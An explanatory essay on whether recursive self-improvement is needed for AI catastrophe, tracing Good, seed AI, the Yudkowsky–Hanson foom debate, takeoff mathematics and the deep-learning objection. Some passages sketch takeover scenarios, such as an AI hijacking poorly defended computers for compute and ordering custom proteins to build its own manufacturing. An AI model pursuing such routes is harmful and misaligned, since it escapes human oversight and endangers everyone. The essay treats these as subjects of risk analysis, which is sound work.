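# Whether AI Catastrophe Requires Recursive Self-Improvement, and How Deep Learning Changes the Answer

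## The question and four meanings of "critical path"

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This was a thought experiment for most of the time since. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers it plausible now because of what the best systems can do in programming, mathematics and research, and how long they can work coherently. Conitzer adds that AI companies are starting to pursue it.

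Early arguments that AI could destroy humanity's future often relied on recursive self-improvement. Then the field settled on deep learning, which produces systems that are expensive to train and that nobody can read the way a programmer reads a program, and some people began to doubt that the old argument still applied. On 6 April 2023, a theoretical computer science student writing as DragonGod raised this doubt on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, in a post titled *Is "Recursive Self-Improvement" Relevant in the Deep Learning Paradigm?* DragonGod leaned towards no, and did not expect seed-AI style self-improvement, in which one system inspects and directly rewrites its own mind, to lie on the critical path to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. DragonGod claimed no great confidence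 in this view and invited readers to argue.

Whether the conclusion is right depends on which step and which outcome it concerns, and on what it means for that step to be on the critical path to that outcome. People who disagree about the conclusion often answer these three questions differently.

### Recursive self-improvement, takeoff and foom

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that writers have used the term "recursive self-improvement" in several ways, often inconsistently. The loosest use covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost everything since the first stone tool used to shape another. The LessWrong wiki's entry, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, also requires the system to get better at getting better. Human progress so far does not meet that standard, because people have accumulated knowledge and tools for some fifty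 thousand years with the same brains. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets a still stricter standard, requiring an AI system to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet" and does not regard the outcome as inevitable.

Current authors use the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" to cover more than a single program modifying itself. Much of the early literature pictured a seed AI, a hypothetical small, well-understood program designed to gain most of its intelligence by rewriting its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the "self" "purely structural", meaning that AI feeds back into the process that makes AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts both an AI that takes its own files as input and improves them and an AI that builds an entirely new system,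 so that AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) include AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computing infrastructure in the loop.

DragonGod's claim concerns only self-improvement in the narrow sense, the seed-AI style. The wider sense also includes AI systems that automate the work of AI researchers and engineers, including building successor models. DragonGod thought loops of this kind were probable, though expensive to run. Replying that AI already writes much of the code at AI companies therefore does not by itself contradict the post.

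Research automation also comes in degrees. AI can assist research, improvements in AI can strengthen that assistance, and the research can become autonomous enough to sustain the cycle. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly insist on distinguishing these. A model that writes useful training code is evidence that AI can assist research, but not that this assistance grows from one model to the next, let alone that the cycle could continue with few people involved.

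Takeoff is the transition, at any speed, from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Foom is a takeoff that is sudden, happening over hours to months, and local, so that one system or project leaves the rest behind. Recursive self-improvement is a mechanism and foom is an outcome, and either could occur without the other. If each round of self-improvement took a year of training, and a dozen companies were doing this in parallel, there would be recursive self-improvement without foom. A single discovery made without AI's help could also, in principle, cause a sudden jump.

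The meaning of "intelligence explosion" is even less settled. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, so that capabilities grow exponentially. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves the phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Exponential growth, e^(kt), does not meet this stricter definition because it is finite on every date, whereas 1/(T − t) passes every bound before the date T. No real process reaches infinity, so growth of the stricter kind must eventually depart from its formula, and how far the formula would hold before then is an open question. AI researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion of either kind will happen, and some of that disagreement may come from the differing definitions.

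### How a deep learning model comes about

Deep learning means building AI by adjusting the numbers in a large neural network, called weights, until the network performs well on data or tasks. Engineers first write ordinary code for the network's architecture, which specifies what it multiplies and adds, and in what order. This code is short compared with the trained network. The weights start out more or less random.

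Next come the data, which for a language model are mostly text, and the training. The computer feeds the network a stretch of text. The network assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a formula scores how far off they were. From that score the training program works out, for every single weight, whether a slightly larger or a slightly smaller value would have done better, and it nudges the weight that way:

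w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as the weight w changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the nudge. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Later rounds of training also nudge weights, but they use tasks instead of text, for instance by rewarding code that passes its tests.

The finished weights hold most of what the network has learned. Nobody chose them individually, and nobody can look at one and say what it is for. Training takes compute, the computing power that developers also use to run models and do experiments, and a large training run can occupy a data centre for months. Anthropic divides the human work into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting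 the results and choosing what to try next.

The one obvious place to improve a seed AI was its source code, but a deep learning system can be improved in several places, including its architecture, training code, data and weights. An AI that is good at changing one of these may be very bad at changing another. The LessWrong wiki's *Recursive Self-Improvement* lists neural networks among the designs that would have a harder time improving themselves than a seed AI.

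### What "on the critical path" can mean

The phrase "critical path" comes from project scheduling. *Best Practice 6*, from the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guide, defines it as the longest continuous sequence of activities in a schedule, which determines the earliest date the project can finish. The guide's example is the interior of a house. Workers lay the carpet and wood flooring in 6 days, then install the kitchen cabinets in 2 and the plumbing fixtures in 3, for a total of 11 days. The laundry-room cabinets are installed at the same time as the kitchen cabinets but take only 1 day. A one-day delay to the kitchen cabinets therefore makes the house a day late, while the same delay to the laundry-room cabinets doesn't change the finish date.

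The house needs the laundry cabinets as much as the kitchen ones. They are off the critical path only because they have a day to spare. GAO warns managers that an important activity is not necessarily critical, and that a mundane one such as training can be. The critical path can also change, because a different sequence of tasks can become the longest when one task finishes early or another runs late.

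In a project of this kind every task on the path is required. Routes to catastrophe are alternatives, and one is enough. Scheduling theory has a name for the difference. Happach (2019), in *Makespan Minimization with OR-Precedence Constraints*, contrasts the standard rule, under which a job can start only after all its predecessors are complete, with a rule under which it can start once at least one of them is. If two preceding jobs finish at times C₁ and C₂, and nothing else holds the next job back, its earliest start is

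- max(C₁, C₂) when it needs both;
- min(C₁, C₂) when either will do.

Applied to the house, the second rule would, unrealistically, let the plumbers begin as soon as either room had its cabinets. The laundry room is ready after day 7 and the kitchen after day 8, so the plumbers would start after day 7 and finish on day 10. The kitchen cabinets could be a month late without changing that date. A delay in the laundry room, whether of a day or a month, would push the finish back by only one day, because the kitchen would be ready after day 8.

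For AI, this means that the fastest open route determines the date of any catastrophe, and that closing this route delays catastrophe only until the next-fastest route leads to it. Sienicki and Sienicki make the corresponding point about risk. Blocking an essential transition lowers the risk from that pathway, but a conclusion about total risk requires looking at the other pathways too.

Here, therefore, one of the claims that hold together in a building schedule can be true without the others, so "self-improvement is on the critical path to catastrophe" can mean at least four things.

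Saying that self-improvement is on the critical path can mean that it is *necessary*, so that catastrophe cannot happen without it. One workable route that avoids self-improvement would refute this claim. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) briefly rejects it because humans might create dangerous superintelligent AIs without help from AIs. This assumes that human researchers could get that far unaided, which people in the seed AI tradition had reason to question. But necessity is still hard to establish, because it requires ruling out every other route, including deliberate misuse of AI that never improved itself.

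It can be a claim about *order*, that the step comes before AI is dangerous. DragonGod's main objection was to this claim. DragonGod expected AI to become existentially dangerous well before any deep learning system could take apart and rebuild its own mind, so the ability would arrive too late to matter. That follows only if the dangerous period is short or its outcome is fixed early. Otherwise, AI that could cause a catastrophe might exist for years without causing one, because its developers keep it under control or because it has no occasion to. Direct self-rewriting could arrive during those years and still lead to a catastrophe.

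It can be a claim about *timing*, that delaying the step delays the catastrophe. Suppose AI research automation only brings forward systems that human researchers would have built some years later anyway. Then the step isn't necessary for catastrophe, but the claim about timing is still true. How much a delay helps depends on the gap between the critical path and the runner-up, as with the laundry room, and on what people do with the extra time.

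Calling a step critical can also be a claim about *decisiveness*, meaning that the step greatly changes the probability of catastrophe. Salib writes that self-improvement is not a necessary condition for doom, but that its probability is a substantial contributing factor in most accounts of AI risk. His own thesis is that AI systems would often have reason to avoid it. Sienicki and Sienicki call recursive improvement a possible "risk amplifier" that is neither necessary nor sufficient. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, an explainer for the news site Axios, writes that crossing the threshold of recursive self-improvement is not a danger by itself, and that the scenario researchers fear also involves a lack of human control and rogue AI agents.

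Much of the argument over the 2023 post is between people who deny necessity or order and people who affirm decisiveness, but they can all be right.

### An example with invented numbers

The figures that follow are made up and estimate nothing. Suppose that there is a 40% chance of rapid self-improvement. If it happens, the risk of existential catastrophe is 30%. If it does not, the risk is 10%. The total is then

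0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18,

or 18%. Now suppose that governments and companies reliably prevent rapid self-improvement and that nothing else changes. The risk falls to 10%. The step is plainly unnecessary, since a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe remains without it, and yet it accounts for 8 of the 18 percentage points.

Preventing rapid self-improvement would remove only 8 of the 18 points of risk, although 12 of them, or two thirds, lie in futures where it happens. Four of those 12 would remain because those futures, 40% of the total, would still carry the ordinary risk of 10%. In general, prevention removes p × (a − b), where p is the chance of the step, a the risk with it and b the risk without it.

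The same formula shows how far the answer moves with the assumptions. Every row below keeps the 40% chance.

| Assumption about self-improvement | Risk with it | Risk without it | Total risk | Risk if prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary but harmful, as above | 30% | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Necessary for catastrophe | 30% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Makes no difference | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Protective on balance | 5% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

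Sienicki and Sienicki allow for the case in the last row. They write that recursive improvement could also improve safety evaluation and defences, so nobody can assume its net effect in advance. If the protective effects were stronger, preventing recursive improvement would raise the risk.

The subtraction also assumes that a world where someone stops rapid self-improvement has the same risk as one where it simply doesn't occur. Suppose that rapid self-improvement mostly happens when companies are racing and careless. Part of the 30% is then due to the carelessness, which a ban on self-improvement would leave in place, so the ban would remove fewer than 8 points. A ban that also slowed the race might remove more. We can't determine the effect of intervening just from an estimate of how often self-improvement and catastrophe would occur together.

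### Superintelligence, strategic advantage and catastrophe

Writers on this subject switch rather freely between three endpoints for the "critical path": superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability; a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others; and existential catastrophe. DragonGod doubted that recursive self-improvement would play much of a role in reaching any of them, but each of those doubts needs its own evidence.

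A decisive strategic advantage is a large lead over rivals, so reaching superintelligence, which is a level of ability, does not guarantee one. If ten companies reached superintelligence within the same month, none of them might have a decisive lead. One actor might also gain such a lead with AI well short of superintelligence, for instance through a temporary superiority in cyberattack against which nobody else had a defence. Rapid, local self-improvement bears more directly on this destination than on the others, since it is one way for a small lead to become a large one. Whether a lead results in catastrophe depends on who or what holds it and what they do with it.

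Catastrophe can also mean several outcomes, of which Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three. Human extinction means that every living member of the species has disappeared. Irreversible civilizational collapse means that people may remain alive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable future. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and any realistic means of regaining it, though people may still be materially prosperous. A disaster from which people can recover doesn't fit any of these categories, no matter how many people it kills.

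The endings differ in how capable the AI has to be. An argument for extinction has to explain why people all over the planet, living in very different circumstances, would all fail to survive or adapt, which is easier to explain if the AI is far more capable than any person. Disempowerment could happen gradually, as institutions delegate decisions to AI systems until nobody can take them back. That requires wide deployment and dependence, but possibly no superintelligence. So self-improvement could be close to necessary for one ending and nearly irrelevant to another, a difference that is lost in a single probability for "catastrophe", like the 30% and 10% above.

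## Seed AI and the original argument for a sudden takeoff

### From Good's machine to the seed AI

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

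His argument supports the first step of this process, because if people can build an ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to build a better one. The argument doesn't settle how much better the next machine would be, how long it would take to build, or whether later steps would be as large. People have argued about these questions since.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, so that teaching it would be like teaching a child. He thought improvement would come from machines designing later machines, or from a machine acquiring new equipment. He did not picture a program editing its own source code. In these respects, the original idea is closer to deep learning than the version that later became famous.

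The famous version of the argument is mostly the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the early 2000s, his best guess was a seed AI. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, by his colleagues Soares and Bensinger, reconstructs the reasoning. In 2003 deep learning didn't work and nothing else worked very well, so it was reasonable to think that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Anyone who did understand it could write a small, clean program and let it do the hard work of improving itself. They would need to understand the design well enough to avoid leaving the entire job to an automatic process, such as the weight adjustment in deep learning, but they wouldn't necessarily have to code every piece of knowledge by hand.

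Yudkowsky made his fullest case in late 2008, in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. In "Recursive Self-Improvement", posted on 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky predicted that AI would probably at some point make a fast, local jump in capability, over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

### Five levels, and what it means to close the loop

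An engineer who designs a bridge relies on a long chain of earlier achievements. Evolution produced brains, people with those brains invented science, scientists developed a theory of gravity, and the engineer applies it. In his post, Yudkowsky divides this chain into levels and admits that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

| Level | What belongs to it | Human example | In an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
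| Metacognitive | The process that builds the mind | Natural selection | Programmers at first, later perhaps the AI |
| Cognitive | The algorithms that do the thinking | Neural circuitry | The AI's core algorithms |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to find things out | Scientific method, mathematics | Its methods of inquiry |
| Knowledge | What the mind knows | How gravity works | What it has learned |
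| Object | The particular problem | Designing a bridge | Whatever task it has |

People already have feedback among the lower levels, as when scientific discoveries lead to instruments that enable more discoveries, but it doesn't reach the brain itself. According to Yudkowsky, people overlook how much the cognitive level contributes because they can't observe it in themselves and would have to compare themselves with chimpanzees to see what happens when it varies.

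Now suppose that someone asks a sophisticated AI to write a chess program. The AI uses its knowledge and algorithms to produce the program, and is itself unchanged. Suppose instead that the task is to find a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories, and that the AI's own memory runs on X. This is also a programming problem, but the AI can install the solution in itself and then approach every later problem, including the next one of this kind, with a better memory. A solution produced at the bottom of the table has become part of the top. Yudkowsky calls this closing the loop, or folding the chain in on itself.

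His illustration is a bond. If it pays a fixed sum every year and the owner spends the money, the total interest received grows in a straight line:

y = m · t

If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the rate of growth depends on what the owner already has:

dy/dt = m · y, with the solution y = e^(mt) when y starts at 1.

At 10% a year, $100 grows to $400 in thirty years if the interest is set aside, but to about $1,745 if it is reinvested annually. The gap is small at first, with totals of $130 and $133.10 after three years.

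In the second equation, if y starts at zero, it stays at zero, because there is nothing to reinvest. Yudkowsky likewise expected a newly built AI to be a "baby" that could hardly improve itself. Programmers would have to keep improving it until its own improvements were large enough to lead to others. He used the equations to explain why past trends were a poor guide to a future with a new feedback loop. He did not believe that equations this simple could describe a real self-improving AI.

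### The premises

Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden takeoff by a seed AI depends on at least five premises, though he didn't present them as a list. Each involves an assumption about how people build AI.

| Premise | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The AI can read its own code | Whatever makes it intelligent is in a form that it can understand |
| It can improve that code | It is good at AI theory as well as programming, and can tell a better design from a worse one |
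| Each round is cheap and fast | A new version works soon after the AI writes it, without long training or new factories |
| Gains feed further gains | Becoming more capable includes becoming better at designing AI |
| Returns do not fade too soon | Many improvements remain, and each brings enough others within reach |

A reader called luzr immediately challenged the assumption about readable code in a comment on *Hard Takeoff*, which Yudkowsky posted on 2 December 2008. Luzr predicted that a working AI's code would be fairly small and already well optimised by people, while the mind itself would consist of a huge number of learned coefficients and connections that the AI might be unable to reorganise. This describes modern neural networks well, though luzr wrote it years before they dominated the field. Luzr still thought a hard takeoff was possible, since an AI could build a better successor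 even if the "self" part of self-improvement might not work. Another reader replied that there is nothing magic about the word "self", and that what matters is whether an AI can write a better AI. On that view, recursive self-improvement in the wide sense remains possible, but without the easy, direct editing that made a seed AI seem able to improve so fast.

The premise about improving the code requires more than programming skill. Yudkowsky argued that to take over its own development, an AI would have to be able to rewrite both its source code and a standard AI textbook. He expected the real foom to begin when it could do AI theory as human researchers do. He guessed this would happen around the time it could handle most of what humans handle. One reader pointed out that this might give people years or decades of warning.

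A program can satisfy the premises about reading and improving code and still not keep improving. An optimising compiler, which translates programs into efficient machine instructions, can translate itself and then run perhaps 50% faster. But the faster compiler makes the same translations as before, so running it on itself again gains nothing. Yudkowsky's other example is EURISKO, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, including some of the rules for modifying rules. The changes helped and led to a few more, but then the improvements stopped.

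These failures show why the last two premises are separate. The compiler gets faster, but that doesn't make it better at designing compilers. EURISKO did get better at changing itself, but it soon ran out of changes it could find. The philosopher David Chalmers formulated a condition that would avoid both failures, the proportionality thesis. It holds that among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

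Whether returns fade depends partly on how much room there is for improvement. *Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong discussion, gives a simple argument for a low ceiling. A program that is 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice before reaching the maximum. This arithmetic holds for a fixed task with a known best method, but it applies less well to a general reasoner, which may benefit from finding a different way to approach the task. Yudkowsky accepted that physics sets limits but thought they might lie so far above the human brain that they would not affect the prediction. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the computational limits on self-improving programs. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defended the premise about returns for the automation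 of AI research, where it is now an empirical question.

The argument doesn't necessarily fail if one of its premises is false. An AI that can't understand its own workings may still improve AI by building successors. If each round of improvement takes a year, recursive self-improvement may still occur, but without a sudden takeoff. The process halts only if gains stop leading to further gains, or if returns diminish early.

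Yudkowsky also did not rely on self-improvement alone. In *Hard Takeoff* he called it the biggest break with the past but "nowhere near" the only factor that could cause a sudden jump. Another was an overhang, meaning unused resources that a new method could exploit at once. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it planned to itself. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the changes would take five years. That is still far too slow for a hard takeoff, so the example also depends on recursive self-improvement. Every later improvement to the code now applies to 10,000 times as much hardware, and may therefore lead to more improvements than before.

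Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) holds that a hard takeoff could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals. Takeoff matters to his argument about danger because it would quickly give the AI enormous power to pursue those goals. In his illustration, the AI works out how to predict the shapes of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that deliver custom proteins within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build its own molecular manufacturing. Hanson had already doubted this part in 2008, remarking that a handful of proteins ordered by post might not be enough for world conquest.

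### The multiplier k

The 2013 paper starts its analysis with an example from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, releasing more neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplier k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Applied loosely to AI, k is the number of new improvements that each improvement lets the system find and make.

Suppose that k is constant and all improvements are the same size. One improvement leads to k more in the next round, those lead to k², and the total is

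1 + k + k² + k³ + …

The total never exceeds 2 if k = 0.5, or 10 if k = 0.9. If k = 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the hundredth round after the start adds about 13,800 improvements by itself. A small difference in k around 1 therefore determines whether the process dies out or keeps growing. If returns fade as the easy improvements run out, k falls.

Yudkowsky uses k to describe three possible futures. With k below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". This happens, for example, if w units of mental work produce only log(w) units of improvement. Reinvesting the proceeds gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. For w = 1,000, using natural logarithms, this gives 6.908, then 6.915, then 6.915 again, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. With k slightly above 1, there is "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up an economy that remains much larger than any one system. Yudkowsky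 attributes roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. With k well above 1 on short timescales, there is an intelligence explosion.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher known for his work on training models from human feedback, rejected the idea that k = 1 was the important threshold. In 2022 he wrote that even very weak systems can have k above 1. The important question is how long a system takes to make a given kind of improvement. A program that found one small improvement a decade would not cause alarm, even if each improvement led to slightly more than one other, which would put k above 1.

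The generation time, which is how long one turn of the loop takes, enters the mathematics directly. If each round takes time τ, the number of new improvements per round doubles every

τ × ln 2 / ln k.

A system with k = 1.1 would double in about 7.3 rounds, which is about a week if each round takes a day and more than three and a half years if each takes six months. A system with k = 2 and six-month rounds would take six months to double, about twenty-five times as long as the system with k = 1.1 and daily rounds.

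Yudkowsky's own example supports this. In the first self-sustaining human-made chain reaction, in Chicago on 2 December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that were released late, as fission products decayed. Yudkowsky notes that if k had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released at once, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times faster for the same k. This is why his explosive scenario specifies a "prompt" k, which counts only gains the AI can reinvest quickly, without first building new chip factories. Christiano objected more to what people expected to happen when k passed 1.

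He expected no dramatic event at that point. Improving AI is one of many things people do, so AI should become good at it at about the same time as other difficult work. It would automate some parts of research while people still contributed to others, and progress would accelerate over years. On this view, one can forecast the speed of takeoff from the speed of ordinary AI research, because k is already above 1 well before takeoff. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that he still expected sudden jumps, but not particularly because of recursive self-improvement.

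### Is a soft takeoff a narrow keyhole?

The boldest step in the 2008 argument is the claim that a gradual takeoff is unlikely. Yudkowsky wrote that when a complicated process feeds back into itself, "it should either flatline or blow up". He argued that a takeoff slow enough for people to follow would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", which he compared to flying through a very narrow keyhole.

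A formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helps to test the claim:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, so that high recalcitrance means little progress for a given effort. Suppose that the system does all the work itself and that its effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the formula becomes the compound-interest equation. If recalcitrance changes as the system improves, a simple generalisation is

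dI/dt = I^p.

An exponent of p = 1 means constant recalcitrance. With p = 0.5, recalcitrance rises as the square root of intelligence, so a system four times as intelligent finds the next step twice as hard. With p = 2, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and doubling intelligence halves the difficulty. Starting from I = 1, the solution is I = e^t for p = 1, and otherwise

I = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p)).

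| Exponent p | I at t = 0.9 | I at t = 9 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 30 | Grows without limit, ever more slowly in percentage terms |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 613 | The same, but slowing less |
| 1 | 2.5 | 8,103 | Grows exponentially |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 10 billion | Goes to infinity at t = 10 |
| 2 | 10 | No value | Goes to infinity at t = 1 |

A soft takeoff does not require exactly exponential growth, which only p = 1 produces, so the keyhole is not as narrow as that single value. Every exponent between 0 and 1, covering a whole range of laws of diminishing returns, gives growth that neither flatlines nor blows up. For exponents slightly above 1, growth does eventually blow up, at t = 1/(p − 1), which is t = 100 for p = 1.01. Up to t = 0.9, the curves from p = 0.5 to p = 1.1 are hard to tell apart. In this family of equations, at least, feedback alone does not have to lead to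 either stagnation or explosion.

The family is too simple to settle the matter. Real progress could come in jumps, and p could change along the way. The numbers also depend on how one measures intelligence, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Yudkowsky expected bottlenecks and sudden insights to make the path uneven, and feedback to amplify the unevenness. That is a reason to expect surprises, possibly including delays.

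The equation also doesn't specify the unit of time. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that the constant m in dy/dt = my can take any value, with no special keyhole value and no line between fast and slow, and asked why nobody had estimated it. If t is measured in days, even p = 0.5 makes a system thirty times as intelligent in nine days, whereas if t is measured in decades, intelligence with p = 2 takes ten years to become infinite.

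Yudkowsky's reply to another critic suggests that he had the timescale in mind all along. He wrote that his analysis "just ends up saying" that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole". Most possible speeds are far too slow or too fast for people, just as most of the universe is much colder or hotter than Earth. This is a different argument about how likely various speeds are. Suppose, for illustration, that the doubling time could be anything from one second to a million years, and that every tenfold range in between is equally likely. The probability that it falls between one month and ten years is then only about 15%.

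The argument is weak because it treats all those speeds as equally likely. The critic answered that AI development starts on a human timescale, because people do the early work, possibly for many years, and that even after that the AI would depend on the human economy for its parts. An AI that gradually takes over from human researchers starts at their speed, so it would have to pass through the keyhole to reach any faster speed, though this doesn't show how long it would stay there.

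Human evolution gave Yudkowsky better evidence for large returns. He argued that the selection pressure on brains was roughly constant, and that progress was steady or slightly accelerating. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus* from its predecessors. In the equation, steady progress under constant effort means that recalcitrance is constant. If effort then starts to grow in proportion to intelligence, p is 1, or greater than 1 if progress was already accelerating under constant effort.

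This argument supports an exponent of at least 1, but it assumes that AI engineers face the same returns as evolution did. It may also rest on a biased sample, because only a species whose ancestors became intelligent can ask how hard it was. *New report*, the post that announced *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, lists correcting for this bias among the paper's topics. According to the same post, an intelligence explosion would probably need far less than Good's starting point, a machine already beyond all human ability.

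### Hanson's many contributors

AI could improve very quickly without one system leaving everyone else behind. Hanson accepted that machines could transform growth. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* reports his prediction that the world economy might double in between a month and a year. Doubling every month would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year, so even his "gradual" picture allowed for very fast growth. But he doubted that a small team, or a single AI it owned, would capture most of that growth.

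Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It picks tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe such a plan, and gave the closest real case he knew. Douglas Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could be used to make better computer tools. His team built a working system based on this idea, and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to an astonished audience. But the team didn't come close to taking over anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

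Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are seldom enough. Tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate among a large community of people who build and use them. He later made the same point about cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, but nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and suddenly build one far better than all others, because cities work by getting many details right. Hanson thought minds were also vast structures of interdependent parts, so he expected them to improve gradually.

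Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. Better tools helped the team, but its members still had the same brains, whereas an AI could improve the mind that did the inventing. This is a good reason not to treat Engelbart as a decisive precedent, but it does not answer the claim about details. If better minds also depend on thousands of separate discoveries, an AI would have to make most of them itself to pull ahead, or get them from others who could use them too. Hanson listed information leaks and shared standards among the things that keep competitors close together, and neither disappears just because the product is a mind.

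The argument for a sudden takeoff depends mainly on how much of intelligence comes from a few general methods rather than accumulated detail. Yudkowsky later counted AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go without studying human games, as evidence for the importance of general methods.

### What was the argument for?

By 2022 people were asking why MIRI had spent so much time on recursive self-improvement when deep learning had progressed so far without it. Soares and Bensinger answered that the critics had forgotten whom the argument was meant to persuade. Around 2008 many people believed that human-level AI was impossible, or that AI could not exceed humans by much. Others thought growth would continue at its usual rate even after machines joined in the research. Recursive self-improvement was a conservative way to show these skeptics that a sufficiently capable AI would soon "leave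 humans in the dust", because the argument relied on an ability that such an AI would plainly have and did not require a forecast of which design would get there first.

They also conceded that seed AI had been Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning, and that MIRI had been slow to recognise how far deep learning might go. They wrote that the "big update" of the preceding decade was that people might stumble into AI with drastic abilities before it did much self-improvement. Such an AI might find a way to kill everyone while its own mind was still too messy for it to improve. But they did not think this refuted the argument, and they still considered it quite possible that self-improvement would play an important part early on.

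One commenter found this account misleading because the Singularity Institute had planned to build a seed AI. In about 2006, the institute used its website to seek money for a long-term project to create a recursively self-improving AI with general intelligence. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture a programming team that gains some deep insights, works in a basement for a while, and produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The commenter thought that people who planned to build such an AI would not regard it merely as a useful example for an argument.

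The commenter has strong evidence of what the institute expected, but it doesn't show that the argument was only about seed AI. The same people could have used the argument both as a plan and as a proof that AI would not stop at the human level. The 2008 posts are consistent with this. They describe self-improvement as one of several sources of sudden jumps, which fits Soares and Bensinger's view. But they also predict a fast, local takeoff, which is a much stronger conclusion than that AI will eventually far surpass people.

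These two conclusions need different premises. For AI to surpass people by a wide margin, the gains have to continue, but a round of improvement may take years and the improved system may be a newly trained successor. For a seed AI to do so within weeks, from a basement, it must also be able to understand its own workings and change them using few resources. Soares later guessed that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes failed to distinguish the threshold for self-improvement from other thresholds at which AI might suddenly become much more powerful. Deep learning most challenges the premises that the code is readable and that rounds are fast and need few resources. It therefore challenges the prediction of a sudden takeoff by a seed AI more than the claim that AI can go far beyond human ability.

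## What a deep learning system can improve about itself

In the original argument, a seed AI would improve itself by reading its own code and fixing the flaws it found. DragonGod argued in a 2023 post that large neural networks contain nothing comparable for an AI to read. Nobody designs the finished network, and training keeps whatever weights work, whether or not anyone could understand them.

Ordinary software is divided into named parts. In a chess program, one function might list the legal moves and another might evaluate positions, so a programmer can rewrite the second and leave the first alone. There is no particular reason to expect training to divide a neural network so cleanly. A model with access to its own weights would have a file of perhaps a trillion numbers, with no notes explaining what they do. DragonGod expected that even advanced interpretability tools, which researchers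 use to work out what the parts of a network do, would not allow the kind of edits that people make to well-written programs.

One reader noted that a programmer can reason about a program's fairly simple code without considering all the data it will process, whereas training puts the equivalent of both code and data into the weights. Another argued that a system can plan improvements to itself only if it has a compressed model of itself, and that networks that owe their abilities to their size may not compress well. DragonGod thought that an AI able to take apart a quadrillion-weight network the way a person might rework a ten-line script would already far exceed human ability.

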